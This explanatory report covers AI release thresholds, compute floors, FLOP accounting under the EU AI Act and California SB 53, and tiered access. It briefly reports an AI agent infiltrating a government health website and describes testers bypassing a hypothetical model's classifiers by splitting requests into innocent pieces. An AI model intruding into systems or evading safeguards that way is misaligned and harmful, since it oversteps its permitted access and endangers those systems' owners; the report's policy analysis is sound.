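# Capability thresholds, compute floors and tiered release in AI policy

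## What a release threshold is and what it decides

Developers of the most advanced AI models must decide whether to release each new model, to whom, and with what protections. Since late 2023, companies and governments have tied parts of that decision to thresholds. A threshold might be an amount of computation or a level of hacking skill beyond which the developer must test the model more, guard it better or release it to fewer people.

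### Models, weights and computation

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, in a fixed arrangement. The weights store what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model, so a developer that wants to control who uses a model has to control who holds its weights.

Training sets those numbers. The developer runs a lot of data through the model, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. A long initial run, called pre-training, gives the model its general abilities, and later rounds prepare it for use or improve particular skills.

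With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface (API). The developer can refuse a request, watch for abuse, close an account or withdraw the model. With downloadable weights, usually called open weights, anyone can copy the model, run it privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

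Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Each operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. People easily confuse training compute with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. Fifty thousand such chips running at that speed would perform about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in twelve weeks.

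### A quantity and a value

In 2024 the governor of California asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a value and puts whoever is above it under more scrutiny. Regulators have long used such rules. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, American banks with at least $250 billion in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, and labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping duties.

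For AI, the quantity can describe the developer (its staff or revenue), the resources used to make the model (training compute or money), the model itself (its test results) or its effects (the number of users). Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to start from the quantity that matches the aim of the rule, and then to ask when it can be measured, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts. It can get test results only once there is a model to test, and it can count users only after release, which is too late for any duty about how to train.

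### Scope, safeguards and access

Public debate often treats "the threshold" as one thing, when thresholds bear on three separate decisions.

Scope is which models and developers the rules cover. It has to be easy to determine early, because a developer needs to know its duties before it spends money on training. Lawmakers usually define scope with a compute floor, so far mostly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, and sometimes add a company-size test. Somebody must examine any model above the floor, but exceeding the floor doesn't show that a model is dangerous.

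A capability threshold is a written description of a dangerous ability. When a model is found to have that ability, the developer must apply safeguards such as request filters, user monitoring and stronger protection of the weights against theft. The research organisation METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared.

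Access decisions determine who gets the model and when. Developers carry them out through staged release, often with a period of trusted access in which only vetted users have the model or its riskier functions. Staged release is the least developed of these instruments in written policy. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that company frameworks and compute rules specify what developers must do as capability rises, but include very little about who may obtain the capability. That is broadly right, though there are exceptions. Meta's framework, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes it, rates a model's risk in the proposed form of deployment, whether closed, limited or with open weights.

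Keeping these decisions apart clears up some disagreements. The objection that 10²⁶ operations do not make a model dangerous is a good argument against choosing safeguards by compute, but a much weaker one against using compute to choose which models to test.

The Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, sorts thresholds by what they measure. Its brief, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists four types:

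- compute thresholds, which are the compute floors described above;
- capability thresholds;
- risk thresholds, which cap the estimated probability and size of a harm;
- outcome-based thresholds, which start from a list of intolerable outcomes and ask whether the model would uniquely enable someone to bring one about.

Compute is easy to measure but only loosely connected to harm. Policymakers care about risk, but nobody can currently estimate it reliably for AI. The Forum regards capability thresholds as a workable compromise between the two, and sees some promise in outcome-based ones. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) similarly treat compute as an initial filter, capability as the main trigger for safety measures, and risk as the ideal but immature test. With any of the four types of threshold, deciding access also requires a judgement about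 users.

### One model through three gates

Suppose a developer has just trained a model called Larch on the fifty thousand chips from the earlier example and wants to sell it. Larch and its numbers are invented.

The scope gate is a training compute floor of 10²⁶ FLOP. Training Larch took 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rules cover it. The developer could calculate this when it booked the chips, and it has already set aside time for tests and, as a precaution, restricted access to the weights. If it had stopped training after ten weeks, the total would have been about 9.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the rules would not have covered the resulting model, even though it would have been nearly identical.

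At the safeguards gate, testers try to draw out Larch's full abilities in biology and hacking. In biology it adds little to what a search engine offers, so it stays under the threshold. In hacking it finds unknown flaws in well-defended software and writes working attacks without help, so it crosses the threshold. Larch can still be released after crossing it. As the Frontier Model Forum explains, company frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. An "enabling capability" threshold identifies the dangerous ability, and the developer then has to decide whether the model is acceptable to deploy with safeguards in place. Larch's developer trains classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers) to block attack requests, and it sets up monitoring of accounts. A team of testers still gets a working attack out of Larch by splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces.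 The developer improves the classifiers and repeats the test, and the testers fail.

Now that Larch can be released, the developer decides at the access gate who can use it. It first gives forty vetted security teams a version with looser restrictions on hacking, so that they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. Six weeks later it reviews the logs, finds no serious misuse, and opens the restricted version to business customers. After another month it opens that version to anyone with an account, which the industry calls general availability. Only the vetted teams have the loosened version. The weights stay on the developer's servers throughout, and the judgement at the safeguards gate depends on this because the classifiers and monitoring protect only a hosted model. If the developer later wanted to publish the weights, it would have to take Larch back through the safeguards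 gate without most of those protections.

Real releases are less orderly because developers often test during training, and some policies require safeguards for the most dangerous abilities during development, whether or not the developer plans a release.

### The two errors

Risk mostly increases gradually, but a threshold divides models at a single point, using a proxy for risk. Some harmless models will therefore fall above the threshold (false alarms) and some dangerous ones below it (misses). An example with six hypothetical models shows what happens when a regulator moves a compute floor.

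| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Dangerous? | Floor at 10²⁶ | Floor at 10²⁵ | Floor at 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Miss | Miss | Correct |
| B | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | Correct | Correct | False alarm |
| C | 3 × 10²⁵ | No | Correct | False alarm | False alarm |
| D | 6 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Miss | Correct | Correct |
| E | 2 × 10²⁶ | No | False alarm | False alarm | False alarm |
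| F | 4 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| **Errors** | | | 2 misses, 1 false alarm | 1 miss, 2 false alarms | 0 misses, 3 false alarms |

Each step down removes a miss and adds a false alarm. No floor gets all six right, because E is harmless but took more compute than D, which is dangerous. To reduce both errors at once, the regulator would have to measure something closer to the danger. Heim and Koessler note that such measurements are harder to make and mostly become available later.

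Models like A are plausible. Heim and Koessler note that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth as much compute as general-purpose models, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on particular kinds of data might be dangerous in one area while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Capability thresholds also produce both errors. Testers can miss an ability that a determined attacker would find, or a model can do well in a simplified test and be of little use in a real attack.

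How much harm each error does depends on the gate. A false alarm at the scope gate makes the developer do some testing and paperwork, but the regulator can undo it. Heim and Koessler, for example, would let companies drop precautionary measures once a model proves safe. A miss there means nobody has to examine the model. This favours a fairly low threshold for scope, though the Frontier Model Forum cautions that if it is too low, large but benign models will overwhelm the evaluators. At the access gate, by contrast, a false alarm can keep a useful tool from the people who defend networks, and a miss may be impossible to reverse if the weights are already public.

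### Capability and harm

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, while a harm threshold describes how much damage an event must involve before a rule treats it as catastrophic. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites the harm threshold in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concerns risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. Tests of a model can't measure how many deaths it would cause, so someone has to work out the steps between the harm and a capability that testers can look for.

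Anterola and colleagues estimate the expected damage from each route to harm by multiplying the number of attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. With made-up figures, 200 attempts a year, a 2% success rate and $50 million of damage per success give an expected $200 million a year. If a model doubles both the attempts and the success rate, the total rises to $800 million, so the model adds $600 million. The method then adjusts the added harm by a factor for how the developer releases the model, which is 1 for a public API. If trusted access cut exposure to a tenth, the added harm would be $60 million, and if open weights doubled exposure, it would be $1.2 billion. The model's capability is the same in each case, so a capability threshold alone cannot account for the difference, which is one reason to decide on access separately.

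The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are poor. Anterola and colleagues describe the values in their cyber model as illustrative, and for biological weapons they found too little evidence to propose any number. Expected annual totals also cannot be compared directly with the $1 billion figure in SB 53, which counts property damage from a single incident. None of the sixteen successful attacks in the example would come near that amount by itself.

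A harm threshold also leaves out likelihood. American aviation guidance considers both severity and likelihood, so failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies mostly ask whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm and pay less attention to how probable that harm is. This can make thresholds stricter than the risk warrants. They recommend that companies first state how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions about a model. They also argue that regulators, rather than companies, are the most legitimate body to decide how much risk is too much.

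These questions became pressing in 2026, when models grew able to find and exploit software flaws with little human help. That year an OpenAI agent infiltrated an Australian government health website. In November, Australia announced plans for binding rules on frontier developers but did not yet say which models they would cover, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). By then, US officials were already involved in release decisions through the review of new models connected with Executive Order 14409. In October the administration had still not published the framework for that review, and which models it covers was an open question, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

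## How compute floors are counted and written into law

To apply a compute floor, a developer has to work out the total number of operations in a training run. A rough estimate is enough for a model far above or far below the floor. For a model close to the floor, whether it reaches the floor depends on which computation counts, and regulators and researchers disagree about that.

### Estimating the total

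For most language models, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model processes in training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, P is the number of active parameters.

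Suppose a model has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those above 10²⁵ FLOP, so this model falls just short. The developer then adds a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the better attempts. If that adds 20% to the original compute, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the floor. The strictest duties therefore apply only if reinforcement learning counts toward the total.

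That addition is about 17% of the total compute in the example, which is realistic. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall that when lawmakers first proposed compute floors, the standard view was that pre-training took about 99% of the compute. By mid-2025 industry observers put the later rounds at 10 to 20% of the total, and many expected the share to grow.

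The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission counts compute under the AI Act. The Commission will base its enforcement on them, but they do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They include the formula above and a hardware-based method, which multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the average share of that speed they achieved. The fifty thousand A100 chips in the earlier example ran at full rated speed. At the 50% utilisation the Commission assumes in its sample calculations, they would need twenty-four weeks instead of twelve. All operations count equally, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to less precise arithmetic.

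The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. For a reported 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, that allows a true value from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵, a range that includes the floor. The developer should document its assumptions and make its first estimate before pre-training begins. If the estimate is above the floor, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If not, it should keep counting compute throughout training and any further development of the model.

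### What goes into the total

The AI Act refers to cumulative compute, and its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. The European Commission infers from this a general rule that all compute contributing to the model's capabilities counts. The reinforcement learning in the example therefore counts, and the model is over the floor. The developer may leave out the compute used to train a separate reward model that scores the attempts.

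Synthetic data is training material generated by another model or an earlier version of the same one. If the data is private, the developer has to count the compute used to generate it, including the compute for samples it discards. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. Compute used to generate public synthetic data does not count, because nobody can reliably tell such data from other public text. Read literally, this rule would let a developer exclude compute from its total by publishing the synthetic data.

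When a developer merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, the compute used to produce those weights counts. Compute used in failed experiments does not count if the only benefit was what people learned from them. In distillation, a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, and the compute used to train the larger model does not count either. This exclusion matters most, because the smaller model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with a small fraction of the larger model's compute.

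Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, object to narrow counts of this kind. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. The model learned in part from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1. They expect that if regulators adopt similar exclusions, developers will move more of their spending into the excluded categories. They propose seven principles:

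1. Count all the computation and other technical spending that goes into developing the model, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned branches.
2. Exclude open resources that the developer obtained free from others. Regulators may still want to count anything the developer itself released shortly before the project, for example within six months. Otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and carry on from there with the count at zero.
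3. Exclude work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, as long as it does not also make the model more capable.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for every estimate and exemption.
6. Set separate floors for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the rules. Human-written data is expensive but takes no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap and takes a lot, so a developer could otherwise choose whichever kept it under a single floor.
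7. Update the floors and the accounting standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

The two approaches give different answers on several common items.

| Item | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, with rejects | Counts | Counts |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count | Does not count if it came free from others |
| Failed experiments and abandoned branches | Do not count if only people learned from them | Count |
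| Weights merged in from other models | Count | Count unless they came free from others |
| Training the teacher in distillation | Does not count | Counts unless the teacher is another developer's open model |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | Counts | Does not count if it adds no capability |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Does not count | Counts |

The Commission's version is easier to administer. If one teacher model trains five student models, a full count must either add all of the teacher's compute to each student's total or divide it among them, and Casper and colleagues do not say which. They accept that grey areas will remain, especially for basic research that benefits several models, and rely on the itemised reports to expose doubtful choices. But their version is harder to game, and it avoids penalising safety training, which the Commission counts because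 it changes the model's parameters.

Some cases are difficult under either approach. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether compute should count twice when a run fails midway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy. They also ask what to do if models keep learning after release, since counting all the compute used to run a model would eventually put many ordinary models above any floor. In a third case, a model above the floor discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses that design to train a new model below the floor. A regulator would have to decide whether the new model inherits any of the old one's compute, and whether the answer changes if people did half the work. Ball and Ramakrishnan think all these questions can be answered, but they doubt that legislators can write the answers down clearly and keep them current.

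### When another company modifies a model

Under the EU guidelines, a model remains the same model when its original developer modifies it after pre-training, or pays someone else to do so, and the compute used is added to its compute total. An independent company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version, with a provider's duties, only if the change is significant. The European Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

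For an original model trained with 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is a third of that, or 8 × 10²⁴. The Commission chose a proportion because training on a given amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model, so a fixed threshold would be harsher on those who modify large models. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original's compute, it uses a third of the relevant floor instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. This substitute can be much stricter. A company modifying a 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP model would have a threshold of about 3.7 × 10²⁵ if it knew the original's compute, and less than a tenth of that if it did not.

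Under this rule, whether a model crosses the floor also depends on who does the further training. In the example above, the original developer's reinforcement learning brought the total to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the floor. If an unrelated company had downloaded the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP model and done the same training, the resulting model would be the same, but the company would have used only 20% of the original compute. That is less than a third, so the company would not become a provider, and the original developer's total would stay below the floor.

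A modifier that becomes a provider generally has to document only its own changes. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risk. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications were large enough to make the modifier a provider, but it expects the rule to matter more as companies use more compute to modify models.

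### The rules in force

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold into American policy in 2023. It required developers of models trained with more compute than that to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators had already adopted the number. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, combined it with a requirement that the training compute cost at least $100 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that no research identifies 10²⁶ as the level where catastrophic risk begins. Supporters of SB 1047 mostly defended the threshold as a rough way to capture the generation of models after GPT-4.

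| Law | Who is covered | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP (figure as of July 2025), by a presumption they can contest; no company-size test | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risk, report serious incidents, secure the model | Duties since August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Transparency and incident reports; safety framework and risk assessments for large developers | In force since January 2026 |
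| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, in a framework similar to California's | Transparency, safety frameworks, incident reporting | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, in a framework similar to California's | As in New York, with annual independent audits | Enacted; audits begin in 2028 |

The EU also has a lower floor. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP still falls outside the definition because it can do only one narrow task, and so does a model that only transcribes speech.

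The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. A provider can contest this presumption when it notifies the Commission, using actual or forecast test results, but it bears the burden of proof. The Commission will not accept planned safeguards as an argument, because it regards them as a way to manage a risk that the model still poses. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The comparison is with the most advanced models at the time, so as the frontier advances it should become easier to argue that a model only slightly above the floor lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission can also put a model below the floor in the same category if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

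The Commission can change the 10²⁵ figure through a delegated act, without a new law. The guidelines give the figure as of July 2025, so developers near the floor should check whether a delegated act has since changed it.

California's SB 53 uses two tests. A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations is a "frontier developer". JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that operations from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and material modifications count towards this total. A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), most of the law's requirements apply only to developers that meet both tests. But National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes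 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists six main duties and reserves only two for large developers, which must publish a safety framework and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from models in use. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports, report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

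Legislators narrowed the bill before passing it. According to the California Assembly's committee analysis, they raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded foundation models below the compute floor, and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust which developers the law covers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the state's Department of Technology must instead review the definitions every year and recommend changes. The legislature then decides whether to adopt them. This gives elected representatives control over the scope but is likely to be slower than the EU's procedure. Bommasani and colleagues had advised that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as update its value. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice, includes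 the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

That report also credits SB 53 with inspiring similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, lists their shared elements as transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes a narrower Connecticut law on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

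California's definitions may not apply unchanged in the other states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with international rules up to June 2026, found continuing disagreement over definitions and scope. Even if two states set the same floor of 10²⁶ operations, a model could exceed it in only one of them if that state counted private synthetic data and the other did not.

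### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these counting problems by regulating large AI companies. In their sample wording, the rules apply to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The amount is illustrative, and they would also consider a test based only on compute spending.

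Part of their case is administrative. Frontier companies change more slowly than their models, and legislators understand budgets better than training methods. A law about companies also would not have to define a "new model", which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine old ones. A company could report at regular intervals, rather than at each release, on any dangerous capabilities it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. A high spending threshold would also exempt start-ups.

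Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that many risks come from the company as a whole and cannot be found by examining one model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from a foreign government, or to vet an employee who later sabotages its security systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute floor, on a task that none could manage alone. It might own a skilled autonomous agent and a much weaker model that has dangerous biological knowledge, and the serious risk may come from using the two together. They compare this to finance, where a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulating individual products suits pharmaceuticals better, because a drug that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous through something its manufacturer does later.

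One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already deal with this in banking, labour and bankruptcy law. They add that attempts to evade the rules would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. SB 53 guards against a similar split by including affiliates in its revenue test.

The more serious problem is that a spending test would miss a small firm that builds a dangerous model. If dangerous capabilities become cheap, many developers with modest budgets could reach them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer to this. They suggest that society would then have to invest heavily in more resilient critical infrastructure, and they maintain that the largest companies would still need rules of their own.

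Their argument is strong on how to regulate a company once a law covers it. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the compute test, because a company's budget is an even less direct measure of what a particular model can do than training compute is. They themselves consider it worthwhile to combine the two approaches, so that training a single model above 10²⁶ FLOP would bring all of a company's risky activities under the rules.

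### Three developers

Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, all sell general-purpose models in Europe and California. A trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, has $20 billion in annual revenue and spends $8 billion a year on AI research and development. B trained a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, has $50 million in revenue and spends $200 million, most of it from investors. C used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to distill a model from another company's much larger one, has $2 billion in revenue and spends $1.2 billion.

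| Developer | EU AI Act (10²⁵ FLOP) | California SB 53 (10²⁶ operations, $500 million revenue) | Sample company test ($1 billion R&D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Covered | Covered, as a large frontier developer | Covered |
| B | Covered, but can contest | Not covered | Not covered |
| C | Depends on the count | Not covered | Covered |

Only A has the same status in every jurisdiction. B used four times the compute of the EU floor but could argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones of 2026. B falls below California's compute floor, and its low revenue would have exempted it from the heavier duties there anyway.

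Whether C crosses a floor can depend on the accounting rule. Training C itself took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The EU count leaves out the teacher's training but includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data. Suppose the teacher has 500 billion active parameters and generated 3 trillion private tokens for C. Generating text takes only the first two of the six operations per parameter, so this adds 2 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹², or 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. C's total becomes 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the EU's strict rules apply. With 1 trillion tokens, C would have stayed below the floor. Under the approach of Casper and colleagues, the teacher's training would count too, unless the teacher was a free open model. If that training took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, C would be well above both the EU and California floors.

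If C had trained the 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP teacher itself, SB 53 would apply to C as a large frontier developer because of the teacher, even though the smaller model is under the floor.

If B's model were the dangerous one, both California's law and the sample company test would miss it. Lowering California's revenue threshold would not help, because B's compute is too low. A rule covering any developer that exceeded either 10²⁵ FLOP or $500 million in revenue would include all three, along with many companies whose models pose little danger.

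Proposals for international agreements to limit AI training differ even more, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a factor of a thousand. All three models would exceed the lowest limit but not the highest.

### Who can check the count

Normally, only the developer has all the numbers needed to calculate training compute. In the EU, the developer reports its estimate to two significant figures and describes its method. If a provider fails to notify the European Commission of a model, the Commission can designate the model anyway and fine the provider. But to catch an underestimate, officials would need training logs or reliable figures for either parameters and tokens or chips and running time.

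Outsiders can rarely get these figures for a closed model, one whose weights stay with its developer. An analyst might guess that a model has between 50 and 200 billion active parameters and trained on 10 to 30 trillion tokens. The formula then gives anything from 3 × 10²⁴ to 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is too wide a range to show whether the model is above the EU floor. Estimates circulated for earlier models. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment cited outside analysts who thought only a few models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude 3.7, from early 2025, just under that level. No outside estimate appears to have been published for the closed frontier models of 2026.

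A cloud provider could confirm how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but might not know which model each chip was training. An auditor with access to the developer's records could connect the two. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues recommend would make this practical by showing which runs the developer had included and why it had left others out. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such audits would burden companies and use up scarce government expertise without making anyone safer. Auditors could spend most of their effort on models near a floor, since precision matters little for a developer like A, which would be above 10²⁶ FLOP even if its estimate were twice the true figure.

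Revenue is much easier to verify, because large companies already keep audited financial accounts. Spending on chips and cloud services also leaves invoices. A separate cost floor would give regulators a second way to find a large project whose reported compute was too low, though they would have to revise the floor regularly as prices fall. *Boiler Wrecks* cites a projection that a 10²⁶ FLOP training run will cost about $31 million by 2029, down from $155 million in 2024.

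## Why a fixed compute floor stops matching capability

A compute floor written into law stays at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP until lawmakers change it, while the training compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Better algorithms and distillation let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations. Extra compute at inference and tools built around a model also add capability after training, and this gain is not reflected in the training compute that the floors measure.

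### Better algorithms and data

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computation. They adopt a more efficient network design, choose a better ratio of parameters to training data, or filter out useless text. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The model took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

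Researchers express this progress as a factor, here called g, by which the compute needed for a fixed ability falls each year. For some time, the standard value of g was about 3. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) examined models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which gives a g of 2.7. This estimate is now dated. It covers only pre-training and predates reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

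Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers, arrived at about 6. They put 179 models on a single capability scale, using results from 38 benchmarks, and assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much capability rises with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. Estimating k requires models that share a training recipe but differ in size. The researchers had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models, whose average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. This estimate depends heavily on k. The value from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, the value from Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

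*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the three estimates, 16 to 60. It uses a simpler method. For each of several scores on a capability index, the author found the first model to reach it and the later models that reached it with less training compute, then fitted a line to show how fast the required compute fell. The median rate is 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average is 57-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

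The individual lines in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from a 2-fold to a 30,000-fold fall. One commenter argued that this spread shows the method is unreliable, and that a few inefficient early models, such as xAI's Grok 3, exaggerate the fall. When the author removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, the median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average dropped to 44-fold. The commenter agreed that 3-fold was too low for this kind of progress, and forecast a roughly 13-fold fall over the next year at one capability level.

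The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues exclude distilled models and measure how quickly better methods improve the leading models, while MIRI includes them and measures how quickly followers catch up. Catching up is easier because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leader's outputs. MIRI also scores reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so part of the gain it measures comes from computation that has moved from training to use.

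The catch-up rate is the relevant one for a compute floor, because a regulator needs to know when a later developer could match a covered model from below the floor, by whatever means. The data on this rate are also the noisiest. Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a figure of 3.2, based on the falling price of open-weight models at a fixed score on a science benchmark, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. That figure measures the cost of running models, so it is only weak evidence for a low g in training.

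All of this assumes that g is the same at every scale, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared modern transformer networks with the older LSTM design in small experiments. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continued to 10²³ FLOP, the advantage would exceed 20,000 times, but that extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that improvements of this kind help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. If so, the compute needed for an ability would fall quickly at first and more slowly as it approached the amount available to small developers.

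Some models already outperform others that were trained with more compute. Epoch AI has estimated that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier in 2025. On Ho and colleagues' capability scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a gap about as large as a year's progress at the frontier. Epoch AI also estimates that GPT-5 used roughly a fifth of the training compute of xAI's Grok 4, a similarly capable model released a month earlier.

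### How long a floor lasts

If an ability takes C₀ operations today, it takes C₀ / gᵗ after t years. It therefore becomes ten times cheaper after

t = ln 10 / ln g

years. The table applies this to an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Yearly factor g | Years until it takes 10²⁵ FLOP | Compute needed after two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 | 1.3 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 | 0.8 | 3.9 × 10²³ |
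| 60 | 0.6 | 2.8 × 10²² |

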